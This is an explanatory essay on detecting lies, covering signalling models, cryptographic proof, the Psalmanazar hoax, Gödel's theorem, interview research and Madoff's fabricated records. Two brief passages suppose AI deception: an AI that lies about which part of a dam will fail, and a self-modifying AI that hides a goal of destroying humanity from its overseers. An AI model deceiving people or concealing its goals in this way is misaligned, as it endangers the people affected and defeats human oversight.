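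*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes a model with an expert, a quack and a judge. In it, the expert has an incentive to be honest because she directly observes something that the quack can only infer. Even a clever quack hasn't observed it, but this protects the judge only from people who lack the knowledge they claim to have. It doesn't protect the judge from Marta, who knows where she was on Thursday, or from an AI that knows which joint of the dam will fail first, because both have the expert's kind of information and can use it to lie.

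Glazer and Rubinstein's honest applicants never make a mistake, but real ones forget what they have read and misunderstand questions. An honest scholar who gets each answer wrong 5% of the time will answer seven questions without a mistake 70% of the time, but twenty only 36% of the time. If the committee in the twenty-question example forgave one wrong answer, she would pass 74% of the time, and a rank 1 liar's chance of passing would rise only to about one in 5,000.

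A detective has a harder problem, because he doesn't know how good the liar is. How much a contradiction should change his mind depends on how often honest people and liars contradict themselves, which psychologists have tried to measure in interviews. If honest witnesses contradicted themselves in 30% of long interviews and liars in 60%, a contradiction would double the odds that the witness was lying. But if the liars had short, rehearsed stories and contradicted themselves in only 15%, a contradiction would halve those odds.

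### Claims that come with their own proof

Some searches seem to be too hard for anyone. In *Honest Signaling in Zero-Sum Games Is Hard, and Lying Is Even Harder*, the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein studied a player who publicly commits to one way of sending signals and secretly uses another. He proved that finding even an approximately optimal scheme of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result covers the hardest cases, and a liar may face an easy one. Cryptographers have looked for problems that are hard in nearly every case, which they can use to make some false claims practically impossible to keep up.

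Suppose someone claims to know which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. If she says 89 and 97, the questioner can multiply them to check her answer, though with some patience he could also have found them himself. If the number has 600 digits, a computer can still multiply the two primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer. Someone who falsely claims to know them still has to produce them, and a good memory or a rehearsed story won't help her do that.

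A digital signature works on the same principle. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Her computer uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that message. To test whether she holds the private key, a questioner can make up a sentence and ask her to sign it, so that she cannot reuse an old signature. Nobody has proved that forgery is impossible, and a large enough quantum computer could forge several kinds of signature in use today. But experts believe that no liar, however skilled, could forge one with existing machines.

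The questioner can test the pair of primes or the signature directly, without looking up anything about the past or relying on the speaker's word. The speaker's claim is therefore checkable, as is a theorem that comes with a proof a computer can verify, and it no longer matters whether the rest of the speaker's story is consistent.

The test covers only what can be worked out from the object itself. If Marta digitally signs a statement that she was at the cinema on Thursday, a detective can check that the signer had the private key matching a particular public key. The detective still needs some reason to believe that the public key is Marta's and that nobody has stolen the private one. Even then, no calculation can prove that Marta was at the cinema.

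## Does every lie sooner or later meet a fact that can be checked?

If Marta went to the cinema on Thursday, somebody tore her ticket, somebody sat behind her, and the camera in the foyer may have filmed her. If she was at the warehouse, none of that happened, but she may have left a fibre from her coat on the door. To lie about where she was, she also has to lie about all of these effects, and she may not know what they all are. Some people conclude that a detective who keeps collecting facts will eventually find one that doesn't fit her story.

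### How one lie forces another

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) defends this view. Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, imagines handing a geologist a pebble and saying that it came from a certain beach in California. The geologist might know at once that this is false, because the pebble is the wrong kind of rock or too rough for a beach. Yudkowsky can't prepare for this, because he doesn't know what geologists know.

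He also describes a liar who claims to have been on a business trip. Asked what it was about, the liar says it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. The questioner is delighted and wants to ring the liar's boss to thank him, so the liar has to say the boss is out of the office. The first lie was hard to check, but the questioner will discover the third if the boss answers the phone.

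A test invented after a lie is told can also expose it. Yudkowsky points out that evidence people did not know they could leave has convicted rapists, and exposed false accusers, years later.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every lie fails. A penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody could look at the Moon and work out whether the penny landed heads or tails. He concludes that liars underestimate how many connections there are between facts, and so take risks they don't know about. The pebble turned out to be a poor example. In a follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he reports that a geologist told him most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so a geologist could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble.

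One reader of the essay objected that most lies succeed because nobody cares enough to check them. Another replied that people now leave digital trails, which would be easy to search in twenty years. A third argued that the truth can also be hard to maintain, because a boss with a well-prepared lie can make an honest employee look like the liar.

### Twenty details and a hundred facts

A simple model shows how quickly connected facts can expose a lie, and which lies last longest. Suppose a story has twenty details, each either true or false. The questioner learns facts one at a time, and each fact concerns three details chosen at random.

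For example, the three details might be whether the witness took a taxi, carried an umbrella and arrived dry. Of the eight combinations of yes and no, one is true. If the questioner learns that it poured all evening, he can rule out the combination in which she walked without an umbrella and arrived dry. In the model, each fact rules out one of the seven wrong combinations, again at random.

If all twenty details are false, the story always has a wrong combination for the three details, and the new fact has a one in seven chance of ruling it out. The story survives one fact with probability 6/7 and a hundred facts with probability (6/7)¹⁰⁰, about 2 in 10 million.

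If only one detail is false, each fact has a 3 in 20 chance of concerning that detail and, if it does, a 1 in 7 chance of ruling out the story's combination. So each fact has a 3/140 chance, or about 2%, of ruling out the story. The story survives a hundred facts with probability (137/140)¹⁰⁰, or about 11%.

| False details, out of twenty | Chance that one fact exposes the story | Chance that the story survives 100 facts |
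|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 11% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | 12.8% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 20 | 14.3% | about 1 in 5 million |

Small lies close to the truth last longest. The questioner needs 30 facts for a 99% chance of exposing a completely false story, but 213 for the same chance with a story that has one false detail.

The liar in this model commits to a story before he hears any of the facts. A liar who can hear the facts first does better. Twenty details allow 1,048,576 stories, and after a hundred facts about 17 false ones still fit on average, most of them wrong in five details or fewer, so he can usually find one to tell. After 300 facts the average is only 0.03, so even he will probably have to tell the truth.

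The questioner eventually wins because the facts are spread evenly over all twenty details and the liar can't add a twenty-first. Neither condition is guaranteed in real life. A thousand facts about trains would not help check Marta's claim that she spent the film thinking about a quarrel with her sister. Liars can also choose where to be vague, and in interview experiments they tend to avoid checkable details. They can add new details whenever an old one gets them into trouble. An eighteenth-century impostor used both tactics for about two years in front of some of the best scientists in England.

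### Why George Psalmanazar came from Formosa

Nobody knows the real name of the man who called himself George Psalmanazar. He was probably from the south of France, and as a teenager he travelled through Europe living on charity. His posthumous *Memoirs* (1764) describe how he first posed as an Irishman who had suffered for his religion. According to a University of Cambridge notice for a 2014 exhibition, the pretence soon failed because many of the people he met knew Ireland well.

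At about sixteen, he remembered his Jesuit teachers praising China and Japan. He knew very little about either, but guessed that most Europeans knew no more and assumed that people there did everything differently. He posed as a Japanese convert to Christianity. He invented an alphabet that ran from right to left, practised until he could write it naturally, and made up a grammar, a religion and a year of twenty months. He forged a travel pass by copying an old one with changes and transferring its seal.

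Psalmanazar later changed his claimed homeland to Formosa, now Taiwan. William Innes, a chaplain with a Scottish regiment in the Netherlands, converted him to the Church of England and took him to London, hoping the exotic convert would win Innes a promotion. By August 1703 Psalmanazar was telling the Royal Society, England's leading scientific body, that he would soon publish a book about his country. Somebody noted in the minutes that he looked "like a young Dutch-man".

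Formosa was a good choice for Psalmanazar. The historian Hung-yi Chien explains in *George Psalmanazar and the fake history of Taiwan* that the Dutch had governed there until 1662 and the English had traded there until 1683, but the British had forgotten most of this within a decade. Psalmanazar was relieved to find that the main European account, by the Dutch missionary Georgius Candidius, was full of absurdities and contradictions. He decided to contradict earlier writers on most points, claiming, for instance, that the island belonged to Japan, not China. When critics quoted Candidius at him, he could reply that Candidius was unreliable.

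He wrote the book in about two months, and it came out in 1704. In it he claimed that Formosans who didn't have to work drank viper's blood at breakfast, and that priests sacrificed thousands of boys a year.

### How he answered his critics

Psalmanazar strictly followed a rule never to correct anything he had said in conversation, however absurd. He had carelessly told someone that priests in Formosa sacrificed 18,000 infant boys a year. Friends pointed out that so small an island would soon have no people left, but he kept the number in his book. They were right, and they could tell without visiting Formosa. If the island had a million people and 40 births a year per thousand, about 20,000 boys would be born each year, so the priests would have been killing nine in ten.

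Psalmanazar answered other objections by inventing new details. When people asked why he was so pale, he said that upper-class Formosans lived underground and never saw the sun. He said his accent came from the Jesuits who had taught him European languages. Some wondered how he could know so much about a country he had left at fifteen or sixteen, so on Innes's advice he added three years to his age. The title page of his book's second edition, published in 1705, advertised a preface "clearly answering every thing that has been objected against the Author and the Book".

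His invented language gave him the least trouble. Innes made him translate the catechism into Formosan and showed the result to several people. They found it so regular, and so different from any language they knew, that they thought nobody of his age could have invented it. Breen (2018) says in *Made in Taiwan?* that it was consistent enough to fool linguists throughout the nineteenth century.

Breen also describes an earlier French editor, Pierre Bergeron, who tried to use consistency as a test. In the early 1600s Bergeron was writing up the travels of François Pyrard, a sailor who had been a captive in the Maldives for five years and was always drunk. Bergeron made him tell each story on several occasions and kept only what stayed the same. That may have been a sensible way to deal with a drunk who was trying to tell the truth, but Psalmanazar, who had an excellent memory and a rule against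 changing anything, would have passed the test easily.

### What Halley could calculate in London

The most determined sceptic at the Royal Society was the astronomer Edmond Halley. Chien describes how Halley presented a 1667 map of East Asia that differed greatly from Psalmanazar's. Halley also asked whether the sun shone straight down the chimneys in Formosa at midsummer.

Halley had never been to Formosa, but he could work out the answer. The Earth's axis tilts by about 23.5 degrees, so at noon on the June solstice the sun is directly above the Tropic of Cancer, the line 23.5 degrees north of the equator. The line crosses Formosa, and no part of the island is much more than two degrees of latitude from it. Light entering the top of a straight chimney six metres high would therefore move only about 20 centimetres sideways before it reached the bottom. In London, where the midsummer sun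 is 28 degrees away from overhead, the light would have to move more than three metres sideways to reach the bottom, so it would hit the chimney wall long before then.

Psalmanazar said that the sun did not shine down the chimneys. Then, perhaps realising his mistake, he explained that Formosan chimneys were crooked.

Halley could have asked about other things that follow from latitude alone. The longest day in Formosa lasts about thirteen and a half hours, some three hours less than in London, and the Pole Star is less than half as high in the sky. A crooked chimney would not have excused a wrong answer to either question. But an impostor could learn all of this from an astronomy book, just as Marta could read the cinema's schedule. And Halley could not calculate what Formosans believed, what they ate or what language they spoke, and these subjects filled most of Psalmanazar's book.

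### Why one witness failed and another succeeded

In February 1704 Psalmanazar argued at the Royal Society with Jean de Fontaney, a Jesuit missionary who had just come back from China. According to William & Mary Libraries' *believable lies*, Fontaney had spent many years in Asia but not in Formosa. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Native of Formosa* says that he didn't know enough about the island to defeat Psalmanazar.

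He was also a Jesuit, and many English Protestants thought that Jesuits lied for their church. Psalmanazar had taken advantage of this by claiming that a Jesuit had brought him to Europe. Anyone who believed him would expect a Jesuit to call him a fraud. For such a listener, Fontaney's denial was almost as likely if Psalmanazar was honest as if he was lying, so it was hardly evidence.

Hans Sloane, a physician and member of the Society, then asked Fontaney to look into Psalmanazar's journey. Fontaney answered that nobody in Avignon, where Psalmanazar claimed to have stayed, knew a man of that name. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because according to the Museum of Hoaxes he received the name at his baptism, after leaving Avignon, so people there might not have known it even if his story were true.

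The decisive witness was Samuel Griffith, a doctor in Suffolk who had gone to Formosa in 1672 as a merchant and physician for the East India Company. Historians can still confirm from the Company's archive that he worked for it. Henry Newman, who later became secretary of a Christian missionary society, discovered that Griffith had been to the island and sent him questions taken from Psalmanazar's book. Griffith rejected the book's account and described Formosa as he remembered it, with only a few mistakes according to Chien. Newman presented the letters to the Royal Society on 20 June 1705, and the Society decided that Psalmanazar's account was false.

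According to *The Psalmanazar Affair and the Birth of Taiwan Studies in Europe* (2020), the Society filed its conclusion in its archive and did not tell the public. The book went on misleading readers on the Continent for decades, though most people in England came to disbelieve it. Psalmanazar thought the book's absurdities had discredited it, and was glad that this saved him from confessing in print while the friends who had defended him were alive.

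The Museum of Hoaxes dates his confession to 1706. Chien's account has no confession that early, but it mentions a printed apology from 1747, in a geography book for which he rewrote the entry on Formosa using real travellers' reports. He spent the rest of his life in London as a writer for hire.

Psalmanazar's lie did meet a checkable fact, but this took nearly two years and depended on Newman finding Griffith. By 1705, English trade with Formosa had been over for 22 years. If Psalmanazar had arrived a generation later, there might have been no one like Griffith to find, and the Society would have had only Halley's calculations and a map.

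### Excuses that logic can't rule out

Halley's question about the chimneys shows a general problem with testing claims. It could test whether Psalmanazar came from Formosa only if Formosan chimneys were straight, as Halley assumed. The wrong answer showed only that at least one of the two, Psalmanazar's claim or Halley's assumption, was false, so Psalmanazar could keep his story by saying that the chimneys were not straight.

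The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they always need other assumptions to predict what an experiment will show. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all beliefs about the world, and held that a person can keep any of them by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call the combined argument the Duhem–Quine thesis.

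Honest people make excuses for their theories too, and some of the excuses are right. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's law of gravity said it should. Astronomers kept the law and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where one of them had calculated it would be. They tried the same excuse for Mercury, but decades of searching found no planet, and Einstein later explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. Anyone with a good telescope could test these excuses by looking for the planet, but nobody in London could check a claim about Formosan chimneys.

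Even an excuse that nobody can check makes a story less likely. Suppose a listener thinks Psalmanazar is equally likely to be a Formosan or a fraud, then learns four awkward facts, such as his pale skin and the dark chimneys. The listener thinks each fact was certain if Psalmanazar is a fraud, but had only a one in four chance if he is a real Formosan. Multiplying the four chances gives 1/256, so the odds that Psalmanazar is honest fall from 1:1 to 1:256, even though he has an excuse for each fact.

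But the one in four depends on what the listener already expects. English readers in 1704 expected distant islands to be strange, and many of them may have found pale noblemen and crooked chimneys no odder than anything else they had read. If a listener puts the chance of each excuse at nine in ten, the four together only reduce the odds from even to about 2 to 3.

### Claims that leave nothing to find

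Psalmanazar always risked that someone would sail to Formosa and look. Some claims don't carry even that risk. If a man says that a dying friend forgave him a debt while the two were alone in a boat, nobody can go and check, because the conversation is over and the only other witness is dead. Even if every event has effects, as Yudkowsky might answer, some are too faint for anyone to detect, like the effect of the penny on the Moon.

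Lies about private matters can also be hard to check. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the safest lie is about why one did something in the past, especially if the real motive was vague and the false one sounds more plausible. Another imagined an AI that changes itself, gains a goal that involves destroying humanity, and denies that the changes gave it such a goal. The commenter thought that without a lie detector or access to the AI's source code, nobody could expose this lie by looking for connected facts until the AI began to act on the goal.

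### A falsehood that no calculation can contradict

Even with unlimited time, a questioner would not always find a fact that contradicts one of these lies, as an example from mathematics shows.

Mathematicians usually reason about whole numbers from a standard set of axioms, which cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. The axioms would be inconsistent if someone could prove something absurd from them, such as 0 = 1. Nearly all mathematicians believe that nobody can. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to give every possible proof a code number, so that "some proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1" becomes a statement about whole numbers. A computer can check whether any particular number is the code of such a proof. Gödel also proved, in his second incompleteness theorem, that if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from the axioms alone.

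If the axioms are consistent, a liar could accept all of them and add one false claim, that they contain a contradiction somewhere.

1. The liar's extra claim is false, because there is no contradiction to find.
2. Suppose that his whole story contradicted itself. The axioms together with his claim would then lead to a contradiction, so it would be possible to prove from the axioms alone that his claim is false.
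3. That would be a proof from the axioms that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem there isn't one.
4. So his story does not contradict itself, although part of it is false.

A questioner can try to refute the liar by checking, in order, whether each number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. The liar can agree every time that it is not, because he accepts ordinary arithmetic and gets the same result from every calculation as an honest person. He only says that the code must be a larger number, and however many numbers the questioner has checked, infinitely many remain.

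The liar has claimed only that the number exists. If he had claimed to know it, the questioner could ask for it and check it, as he could with someone who claimed to know the two prime factors of 8,633. A witness who insists that a letter somewhere will clear him has some of the same protection, but there are only so many places to search for the letter.

If the liar's claim were true, a long enough search would reach the number and prove him right. But no search can confirm the opposite claim, that there is no contradiction, so the questioner can't treat a failed search as proof against the liar.

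The questioner can still have good reasons to reject the claim. If he thinks the axioms are true of the whole numbers, he must also think they are consistent, since true statements can't contradict one another. In 1936 the German mathematician Gerhard Gentzen proved that they are consistent, using a principle that does not follow from the axioms. But the liar can refuse to accept that principle, and the questioner can't do any calculation that proves him wrong.

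## Do human liars fail on their own story or on the evidence?

Psychologists usually study lying by staging it. They might ask some volunteers to steal a wallet and deny it, ask others to run an innocent errand in the same place, and then interview everyone as a suspect. The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility* combines 52 studies of lying, with about 4,370 participants and 257 results, to test whether liars are less consistent than truth tellers.

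An interviewer can check four kinds of consistency. **Within-statement consistency** is how well the parts of one interview fit each other, such as the time of Marta's train and the start of her film. **Between-statement consistency** is how well her account on Friday matches the one she gives a week later. **Within-group consistency** is how well her account matches her husband's when the detective interviews them separately. **Statement-evidence consistency** is how well her account matches the gate log or any other evidence that doesn't come from the suspects.

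The studies scored consistency on different scales, so the preprint reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of truth tellers and liars divided by how widely scores vary within each group. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What the interviewer compares | g | Rough 95% interval | Chance that a truth teller is more consistent than a liar |
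|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.41 | 56% |
| Repeated statements by one person | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 | 51% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 | −0.26 to 1.04 | 61% |
| Statement and evidence | 1.38 | lower end above 0.55 | 84% |

The intervals are approximate and based on the preprint's p-values. For example, a p-value of 0.026 means that 0.22 is about 2.2 standard errors above zero, so one standard error is about 0.1. The last column is for one truth teller and one liar picked at random, where 50% is chance level. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

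When people repeated their stories, liars were as consistent as truth tellers. In the preprint's analysis, the results are nearly ten times as likely if liars and truth tellers don't differ as if they do. Within a single statement, liars were slightly less consistent, mainly because of a few outright contradictions, but the results are only 1.9 times as likely if there is a difference as if there isn't. The studies of groups are too few or too varied to settle the question. Their interval runs from liars being somewhat more consistent than truth tellers to being much less consistent.

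Only the comparison with evidence clearly separates liars from truth tellers. This supports the view that lying becomes hard when a claim can be checked, because the other comparisons use only what the suspects say. An asylum officer who has only a claimant's two interviews to compare is therefore likely to struggle to tell whether the claimant is lying.

Real detectives would probably see a smaller gap than 1.38, though, because the researchers set up the crimes and so always had evidence that bore on the suspect's story. The gap was also larger when the interviewer revealed the evidence late or gradually.

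### Liars repeat and truth tellers reconstruct

In 1999 the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall suggested why repeated lies might be as consistent as repeated truths. Liars know that contradictions look bad, so they settle on a story and repeat it. Truth tellers expect people to believe them, so they seldom prepare, and they rebuild the event from memory each time they describe it. An honest Marta might mention the rain only in her second interview, and leave out the noodles.

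Granhag and Strömwall later tested this with a colleague by sending some pairs of volunteers to lunch and asking other pairs to pretend that they had gone. The researchers interviewed each person twice and found only three contradictions in total. The truth tellers added more new information in the second interview than the liars did. Another 120 people rated the statements for consistency and gave the liars slightly higher marks, though the difference could have been due to chance.

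In an earlier experiment by Wagenaar and Dalderop, six pairs of people visited a zoo and six pairs invented a visit. Partners who lied agreed with each other more than partners who told the truth, so a detective who relied on agreement would have trusted the wrong pairs. The sample of twelve pairs was tiny.

Truth tellers do not always change their accounts more. Granhag and Strömwall also staged a violent event and interviewed witnesses three times over eleven days. Some told the truth and others covered for the attackers. This time the liars added more new details. These truth tellers had plenty of time to prepare, unlike those in the lunch experiment, so preparation may affect an account's stability more than honesty does. Nobody directly contradicted themselves in the statements the researchers analysed. Jehiel's model of the forgetful liar applies only when people lose track of their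 lies, which volunteers with one short story to remember rarely do.

An interviewer who treats every change in a story as a sign of lying will also misjudge honest people. In *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, Gilbert and Fisher had people recall an event twice, with different prompts. Details that people gave both times were accurate 95% of the time, compared with 93% for details they gave only the first time and 87% for details they gave only the second time. Only contradictory details were unreliable, at 49%, and they were rare.

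### Questions that the liar has not prepared for

Liars can repeat only what they have rehearsed, so an interviewer can test them with questions they didn't expect. In 2009, Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed the members of pairs who had eaten lunch together and pairs who were only pretending they had. The lying pairs agreed as well as the honest ones on expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, but contradicted each other more on unexpected ones, such as who finished eating first.

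The interviewer can also ask for the same information in a different form. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, had some volunteers do tasks in a room, such as turning on a radio and completing a puzzle, while others only claimed to have done them. Each person described the items in the room twice, either in words both times, in a sketch both times, or once in each form. Liars were less consistent than truth tellers overall, and the gap was wider among those who switched forms. Leins and colleagues explain that people who have seen a room have a rich memory of it, whereas liars have only an idea of what it contained.

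*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports a similar result from repeated interviews that made it hard for liars to just repeat a story. In these interviews, consistent answers were a sign of truth and evasive answers a sign of lying. The researchers first counted an evasive reply given twice as consistent, but they got much the same result when they repeated the analysis without those replies.

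Rehearsal hardly helped liars in more artificial experiments. Walczyk and colleagues used an automated interview with questions about people's backgrounds and recent activities. The odds of giving consistent answers were ten times as high for truth tellers as for unrehearsed liars, and eight times as high as for rehearsed liars.

These experiments are the best evidence that lying is harder even when the questioner has nothing to look up, but they fall slightly short of proving it. The differences in realistic interviews were only small to medium, and the liars in the lunch and radio experiments had no real event to borrow. If Marta ate at the noodle counter on Wednesday, she can use that memory in her lie, saying where she sat and drawing the room in whatever order the detective likes.

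### Asking first and showing the evidence later

Suppose the detective already has the gate log when he meets Marta. If he first tells her that her card didn't go through the gate on Thursday, she can say that she bought a paper ticket. If he first asks how she travelled, whether she had her card with her and whether anyone else uses it, she will probably describe Wednesday's journey. When he then shows her the log, saying she bought a paper ticket would contradict the account she has just given. A passenger who had really bought one would have said so before she knew why it mattered.

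In a technique psychologists call Strategic Use of Evidence, the interviewer works out before the interview how an innocent person could explain each piece of evidence. The interviewer then asks about those explanations without revealing the evidence, and discloses it only when the suspect has committed to an account.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the technique with 82 police trainees in Sweden, half of whom they had trained to use it. Each trainee interviewed one mock suspect about a theft. In a similar experiment a year earlier, the guilty volunteers stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, while the innocent ones only moved the briefcase as they looked for a film. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell suspects in either group that their fingerprints were on the briefcase. An innocent suspect has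 no reason to hide that he touched it, but a thief who doesn't know about the fingerprints may well deny it.

Hartwig's trained interviewers judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) for the untrained ones. The trained interviewers did equally well with liars and truth tellers, so they were not simply more suspicious. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while training made no significant difference to how often truth tellers did. With only 41 interviews in each group, these figures are uncertain. In a much larger group, the success rate with training could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

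In later versions the interviewer reveals the evidence in steps. He might start with "we have information that you were in the neighbourhood" and end with video of the suspect entering the house. A liar who adjusts his story at each step will contradict what he said before, so the evidence also makes his own story less consistent. In two experiments by Granhag and colleagues in 2012, one with single suspects and one with groups of three, this approach produced the widest gaps between liars and truth tellers. In another experiment, the gap was widest when interviewers asked specific questions and narrowest when they only let suspects tell their story freely, which allows a liar to leave out anything incriminating.

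Holding back all the evidence until the end of an interview doesn't always help detect lies. In one experiment, five police officers interviewed people who had played either a terrorist or a builder in a computer game. When the officers kept the evidence until the end, they correctly identified 54% of the liars and 42% of the truth tellers, no better than when they showed it at the start. When they released it gradually, they identified 67% of the liars and 74% of the truth tellers.

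*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones, and did so more when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually than early. But the review also found signs of small-study effects, where smaller studies tend to report larger gaps. This can happen when researchers don't publish small studies that find nothing, so the true gaps may be narrower than the published ones.

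Police forces would also have to train many people to interview in this way. In *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2025) had trainees practise on suspects played by an AI, and reported preliminary evidence that the skill carries over to mock interviews.

### Counting the details that someone could check

A detective who has no evidence yet can still judge a story by how much of it he could check. Galit Nahari, Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced this method, the **Verifiability Approach**, in 2014. *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (Vernham, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) describes the dilemma behind it. Liars want to give many details, because detailed accounts sound honest, but they don't want to give the police anything to check. They therefore choose details that are hard to check, such as having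 seen some joggers in the park. An honest person is more likely to say that she met her friend George at the entrance at 9:15.

Two meta-analyses of this approach appeared in the same month. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 studies with 1,532 participants and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details (g = 0.42) and that these made up a larger share of what they said (g = 0.49). Liars gave slightly more uncheckable details, but that difference was too uncertain to tell the groups apart. The result was affected by whether interviewers used an "information protocol", which means telling people beforehand that their statements may be checked. The idea is that an honest person can respond to the warning with more names and times, while a liar can't safely do so.

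*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) covers 28 studies and reports an effect of 0.49 for the number of checkable details, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.74. It reports no clear difference in uncheckable details. The effect for checkable details was substantially larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi. It was smaller when the researchers offered people an incentive to appear credible, which real suspects have.

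With an effect size of 0.49, liars and truth tellers give similar numbers of checkable details. If those numbers follow bell curves of the same width in both groups, the curves overlap by about 81%, and an interviewer using the best cutoff would be right about 60% of the time.

The approach may work better when two people claim to have been together. False alibi witnesses are probably common. Vernham and colleagues cite one survey in which 61% of people thought they could find somebody to support a false alibi, and another in which 82% said they would lie for a romantic partner. Their experiment used 59 pairs of friends. The honest pairs walked round a park together and answered questions about what was there. In each lying pair, one friend did this alone while the other stole £20 from a purse in an office. All pairs then claimed to have been in the park together, first in separate written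 statements and then in a joint one.

A lying pair's alibi witness could describe the park well because he had been there. He was more like Marta with her borrowed Wednesday than like the liars who had to invent a lunch. The researchers therefore counted only details that could prove both friends were there, such as a camera or a third person who had seen them together, and not one friend's word for the other. The honest pairs gave more of these details than the lying pairs. They also gave more in their joint statement than they had separately, while the lying pairs did not.

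Untrained people can use a simple form of the approach. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had people read truthful and deceptive written alibis. Readers who judged honesty however they liked were right 50 to 52% of the time, no better than chance. When other readers rated only how checkable each alibi was, their average ratings classified 69 to 70% of the alibis correctly. The readers did not check any facts, so the clues must have been in what the writers included or left out.

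Readers who rated only how detailed each alibi was did nearly as well, at 65 to 67%. In another experiment, interviewers who used detail alone to judge people face to face were right 79% of the time, though they judged only 44 people. Liars may therefore struggle partly because they find it hard to produce detail at all, whether or not anyone could check it. This supports the idea that lying is harder in itself. But the liars may also have held back because they worried that someone would check their stories, even though nobody did.

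A liar who learns how the interviewer is judging him can change what he says. For example, he can invent a 9:15 meeting with George, which will make his account look more honest unless somebody checks with George.

### Volunteers and real suspects

Most of the volunteers in these experiments were students, and the crimes were trivial. An experimenter had told the liars to lie, and those who failed lost a small reward at most. Real suspects may be more frightened, which could make them worse at lying, but they may also have prepared for weeks or have years of practice. The experiments can't show which of these matters more. Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues argue in *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure* that interviewers need to adapt laboratory methods before using them in real cases, and they draw on the experience of homicide and robbery investigators to do so.

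The results also depend on how researchers score consistency. *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* points out that an account as a whole is either consistent or not, but researchers can count its contradictions or rate them on a scale. Counting and rating can reveal smaller differences, so two teams that score differently could reach different conclusions from the same interviews.

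The share of liars also differs. Experimenters usually make half of their suspects guilty, but some legal psychologists think the share among real police suspects is closer to 95%, because the police usually have some reason to arrest them. If so, an interviewer who called every real suspect a liar would be right 95% of the time, more often than Hartwig's trained interviewers, but would never clear an innocent person.

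When few people are lying, most accusations can be false even if interviewers are usually right. Suppose an insurer interviews 1,000 claimants, of whom 50 are lying, and its interviewers are as accurate as Hartwig's. They will catch about 43 of the liars but also accuse about 143 of the 950 honest claimants, so fewer than one in four of the people they accuse will be lying. Even when someone contradicts the evidence, an interviewer should therefore look for explanations other than lying, including a mistake in the evidence.

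## What makes a record or measurement a real test of a story?

The psychologists who compared suspects' stories with evidence could rely on the evidence because they had staged the crimes themselves. In ordinary life, the person under suspicion often supplies the evidence. An investor who doubts his fund manager looks at statements the manager sent him, and an auditor starts from the company's own books. A lying manager can falsify both to match his story.

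### Madoff's invented trades

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, using money from some investors to pay others who withdrew theirs. He claimed to be buying shares in large American companies and option contracts that would limit the losses if prices fell, but the trades were fictitious. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

Madoff's staff made up the trades afterwards, so they could use prices that had really occurred. According to ABC7 New York's *Ex-Madoff trader pleads guilty in plea deal in NYC*, the trader Kugel told the court that he searched old newspaper stock tables for each share's daily price range and trading volume. He needed the volumes because anyone with the same newspaper could have spotted a fake trade larger than that day's real trading. Financial Advisor reported in *Madoff's Ex-Finance Chief Testifies Fake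 Trading Was Obvious* that a colleague received such prices on index cards in a small metal box about once a month.

An investor with Madoff could check that the prices on his statement matched the newspaper and that each month's balance followed from the last. Neither check could expose the fraud, because Madoff's staff could look up the same prices when they made up the statements. Marta could likewise look up the cinema schedule before she spoke to the detective.

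The staff prepared other records for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC later alleged that two programmers generated thousands of pages of false records, including fake reports from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds shares for American brokers and records how many each has. Justice Department prosecutors alleged that the programmers also changed the names of account holders, to help explain why the SEC would not find clients' shares at DTC. Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Frank DiPascali, Jr*, a summary of the case against Madoff's finance chief, mentions a list of supposed trading partners for the options. The staff had chosen firms that regulators were unlikely to contact.

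### The letter that the examiners never sent

In 2009 the SEC's inspector general hired consultants to review two examinations of Madoff's firm, from 2004 and 2005, and to make the enquiries the examiners had left out. The inspector general published their results in *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

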